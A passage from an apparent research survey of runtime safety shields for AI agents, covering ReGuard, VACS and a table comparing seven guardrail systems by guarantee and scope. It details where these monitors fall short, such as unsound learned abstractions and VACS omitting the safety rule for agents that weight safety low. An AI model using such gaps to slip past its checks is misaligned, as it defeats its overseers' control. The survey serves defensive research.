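In the most relevant test for general-purpose agents, ReGuard gave free-text advice to a driver that was another language model. When ReGuard gave advice only at dangerous moments, the driver's failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. When the driver responded only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 68% to 57%. However, the researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so it only had to word the advice persuasively. Real drivers may also respond differently.

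Pandya and colleagues note that their method needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs, and that each guardrail works for one fixed specification. A road or a shopping cart is easy to simulate, but no comparable simulator exists for most of what an office assistant does.

### Shields for several agents

*VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gives a separate shield to each agent in a panel of language models that answers mathematical, medical and cybersecurity questions. Each shield checks its agent's reasoning steps against formal rules and, as in the platoon of cars, relies on the other agents to keep their guarantees. Together, these guarantees imply that the panel's reasoning is consistent. An agent abstains if all its candidate steps fail the check.

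The panels answered between 85% and 95% of the questions correctly, with almost no logical inconsistencies. Zhang and colleagues describe the guarantee as operational, meaning that no step that failed the check takes effect, though all the candidate steps may still be wrong. The system also infers from each agent's past behaviour how much weight it gives to five values, including safety, and leaves the rules for values with very low weight out of that agent's shield. An agent that has given safety little weight may therefore get a shield without the safety rule, which is the opposite of what a gatekeeper needs. The panel's final vote can still consider safety if another agent gives it enough weight.

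### What no system yet combines

A gatekeeper for general-purpose AI would need a model of the world, a sound abstraction of that model, and the ability to check open-ended actions. The model would have to be learned, since nobody can write one by hand. The table compares the seven systems on these points.

| System | Where the model comes from | What it guarantees | What it can check | Where it was tested |
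|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENTOR | A manual that a language model translates into rules | Tool calls obey the formal rules, if the labels are right | Calls to listed tools, with open-ended arguments | Office, retail, airline, banking and healthcare tasks |
| Agent-C | Formal rules that developers write | Tool calls obey the formal rules | Calls to listed tools, with open-ended arguments | Retail and airline tasks |
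| ProbGuard | Recorded runs, described by a few hand-picked conditions | A bound on the error of its predictions, given far more data than the tests used | Any behaviour, as far as the conditions capture it | Household tasks and driving |
| SafePred | The general knowledge of a language model | Nothing formal | Actions on a computer | Computer and web tasks |
| DreamGuard | Recorded runs of agents | No limit on missed hazards | Tool calls | Four agent-safety benchmarks and live agents |
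| ReGuard | Trial and error in a simulator | Nothing formal once a network estimates the value | Text, including whole sentences in one test | Driving, shopping and advice to a driver |
| VACS | Formal rules for five values, with learned weights | Reasoning steps pass the check | Reasoning steps extracted from text | Mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity questions |

None of these shields has all three properties. MENTOR and Agent-C have the most dependable guarantees because their models describe rules and tool results, which are much simpler than the world. SafePred, DreamGuard and ReGuard have learned models and can evaluate actions that nobody listed in advance, but their abstractions are not sound. ProbGuard is in between, with a learned model and a statistical bound, but it represents the world as the answers to a handful of yes-or-no questions.

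Researchers have built systems with each pair of three properties: a learned model, a sound guarantee and open-ended actions. Reed and Lahijanian's satellite shield used a learned model and an abstraction that was sound under stated assumptions, but it covered only 35 fixed actions. The predictive guardrails combine learned models with open-ended actions, but lack a sound guarantee. MENTOR handles unlimited arguments with an exact game, but doesn't learn a model of the world. Adding the missing property is difficult in every case because an error bound for a learned model requires similar actions to have similar effects, which is often not true of text and code.

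Designers could still put a rule-based shield and a learned predictor in front of the same agent and allow only actions that both accept. The predictor could only block more actions, so its mistakes would not weaken the guarantee that the agent follows the rules. But those mistakes could leave the agent with no allowed action. If the predictor wrongly rejected both the train and the economy flight to Chicago, the agent could neither make the booking nor declare the task finished.
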